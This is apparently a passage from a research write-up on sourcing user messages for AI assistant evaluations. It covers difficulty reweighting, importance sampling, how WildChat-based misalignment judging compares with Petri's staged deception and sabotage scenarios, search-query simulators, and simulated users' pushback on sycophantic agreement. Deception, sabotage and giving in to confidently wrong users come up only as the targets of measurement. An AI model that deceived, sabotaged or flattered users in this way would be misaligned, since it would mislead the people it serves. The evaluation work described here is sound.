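Prompts can be grouped by difficulty instead of subject. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites benchmark prompts in different writing styles, and some of the rewrites fail. If rewrites of hard prompts fail more often, the remaining set is easier than the original. To correct for this, the study sorts the original prompts into ten groups by how well models do on them and weights each group by its share of the original benchmark. Testers who discard unusable drafts from a simulator could do the same.

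The method assumes that simulated messages of each type are as hard for the assistant as real ones. If the simulator's health questions are all complete, but half of the real ones leave out the patient's age, giving health questions the right weight doesn't correct for the missing incomplete ones. The tester would have to measure complete and incomplete health questions separately, which is impossible if the simulator never wrote an incomplete one.

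Reweighting can't estimate the failure rate for a type of message that isn't in the test. In the example above, suppose the 1.3% applies to only 95% of real messages, and the other 5% are long pasted documents, which the simulator never produces. The messages it does produce contribute 0.95 × 1.3%, or about 1.2%, to the overall failure rate. The pasted documents could add between 0 and 5 percentage points, depending on how often the assistant fails on them, so the overall rate is between about 1.2% and 6.2%.

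The same limit appears when testers weight individual messages, as *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) does to predict a model's score on one coding benchmark from its results on another. The weight of message x is

w(x) = P_real(x) / P_test(x)

If P_test(x) is zero, x never appears in the test, so it can't be weighted. If P_test(x) is very small, a few messages get very large weights. For example, if a type of message makes up 10% of real use but the simulator writes it once in 1,000 messages, a 1,000-message test has one example, and whether the assistant fails on it changes the estimated failure rate by ten percentage points. The remedy is to get more messages of that type, either from a log or by prompting a base model with real examples.

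### Why WildChat and Petri rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers. They had the models reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They gave the judge no list of categories because developers disagree about what a model should refuse.

Eleven of these models also appear in a chart in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike of Anthropic. The chart's scores come from Petri, in which an assistant model writes the user's messages. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. If there were no ties, one model's rank differed by two places and two others' ranks differed by one.

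The agreement is surprising because the tests have so little in common. Petri stages long scenarios about deception or sabotage, while about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that also determines what a model does when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about the serious failures that Petri is meant to find.

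Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. According to Leike, Anthropic's models became much better aligned within six months of 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved at around the same time. If newer models are better in most respects, two tests can rank models in nearly the same order just by separating old from new. Comparing models released within a few weeks of each other would be a harder test of whether the two methods agree.

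The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, because OpenAI trained both the judge and those models to follow the same ideas of good behaviour. When Sheahan and Carroll used o3 as the judge instead, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same preference. They also had to infer the names of some models in Leike's chart from their release dates.

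### Does wording matter for a ranking?

Realistic wording probably adds little if the aim is only to rank models that differ widely. Petri's user messages are the kind that detectors recognise easily, but they still produced nearly the same ranking as messages from real people. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, playing the user, overrated assistants by 18% of the scale. That error would matter for a claim about user satisfaction, but not for a comparison in which every model's rating was inflated by about the same amount.

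Finer comparisons are much less reliable, even with real messages. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models separately for each kind of failure, the WildChat order had an average correlation of only 0.57 with the order in real use. In the companion paper, WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. More realistic wording can't improve on these figures by itself, since people wrote all the user messages behind them. A tester comparing two similar models would gain more from a larger sample, newer conversations or a second judge from another developer.

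Realism matters more when the result is an absolute figure. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested this on search, where the user's words directly determine what the system finds. It measured results with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when relevant passages come near the top. On the harder of two sets of questions, searches with the real queries averaged 0.016, and queries from a prompted assistant scored 0.136 higher. Telling the assistant to be brief reduced this excess only to 0.087. Queries from a small model fine-tuned on real ones were longer than the assistant's brief queries, but their excess was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero.

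On the harder questions, the real query found nothing relevant in 86% of cases. The prompted assistant's simulated query found something relevant in 57% of those cases, and the fine-tuned model's did in 14%. A developer relying on the prompted assistant would therefore have missed most of the failures. On the easier questions, no simulator was measurably biased.

Zerhoudi and colleagues add that the more realistic simulator didn't change how the search systems ranked. But in that test, the simulator only judged the passages that each system had found. It didn't write the queries, so the wording of its messages couldn't affect the ranking. The "real" queries also came from the benchmark's organisers, not from people looking for something they needed.

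### Matching the source to the test

Testers must simulate the user to see what happens after the target's new reply, but a simulator that writes in a realistic style may still react differently from real users. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had simulators write the next user message in WildChat conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

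Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. It objected 16% of the time after endorsements that a judge considered correct and 58% of the time after incorrect ones, while real users objected 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna refuted it, even though it was supposed to be simulating the user who believed it. This makes Luna a poor choice for testing whether an assistant gives in to users who are confidently wrong.

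Adding real users' reactions to the prompt brought Luna's overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but didn't make it distinguish between challenges and endorsements. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between them but pushed back too often, after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. Huang tested only prompted assistants, and the judge came from the same family as Luna. One of two alternative judges found that Luna and real users responded almost identically to challenges and endorsements, so the result needs confirmation.

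Many tests will need more than one source. A developer with logs can replay them to measure common failures, use them to find how common each type of message is, and simulate the types that are too rare to sample. A developer without logs can start with WildChat for chat-like uses, but there is no equally well-tested source for agent work.

| Source | Realism | Steerability | Multi-turn use | Privacy | Best use |
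|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real logs | Highest, for the people and period they cover | Low: testers can select messages but not order new ones | Real up to the new reply, with nothing after it | Needs consent and removal of personal details | Estimating how often common failures occur |
| Prompted base model | High for opening messages if the examples suit the product | Moderate: messages can stray from the description | Weak: tends to drift | Real examples stay in the prompt, where developers can delete them | Varied single-message tests without training |
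| Fine-tuned simulator | High in style, less so on complicated tasks | Moderate: may omit or invent requirements | Good for open-ended conversations, including when users leave | May repeat private text from its training data | Conversations in which the user's habits affect the score |
| Prompted assistant | Low in style, and reactions vary by model | High: follows detailed plans and scripts | Can sustain long scenarios, but is often too cooperative | Needs no user data | Audits of specific scenarios and rough rankings of models |
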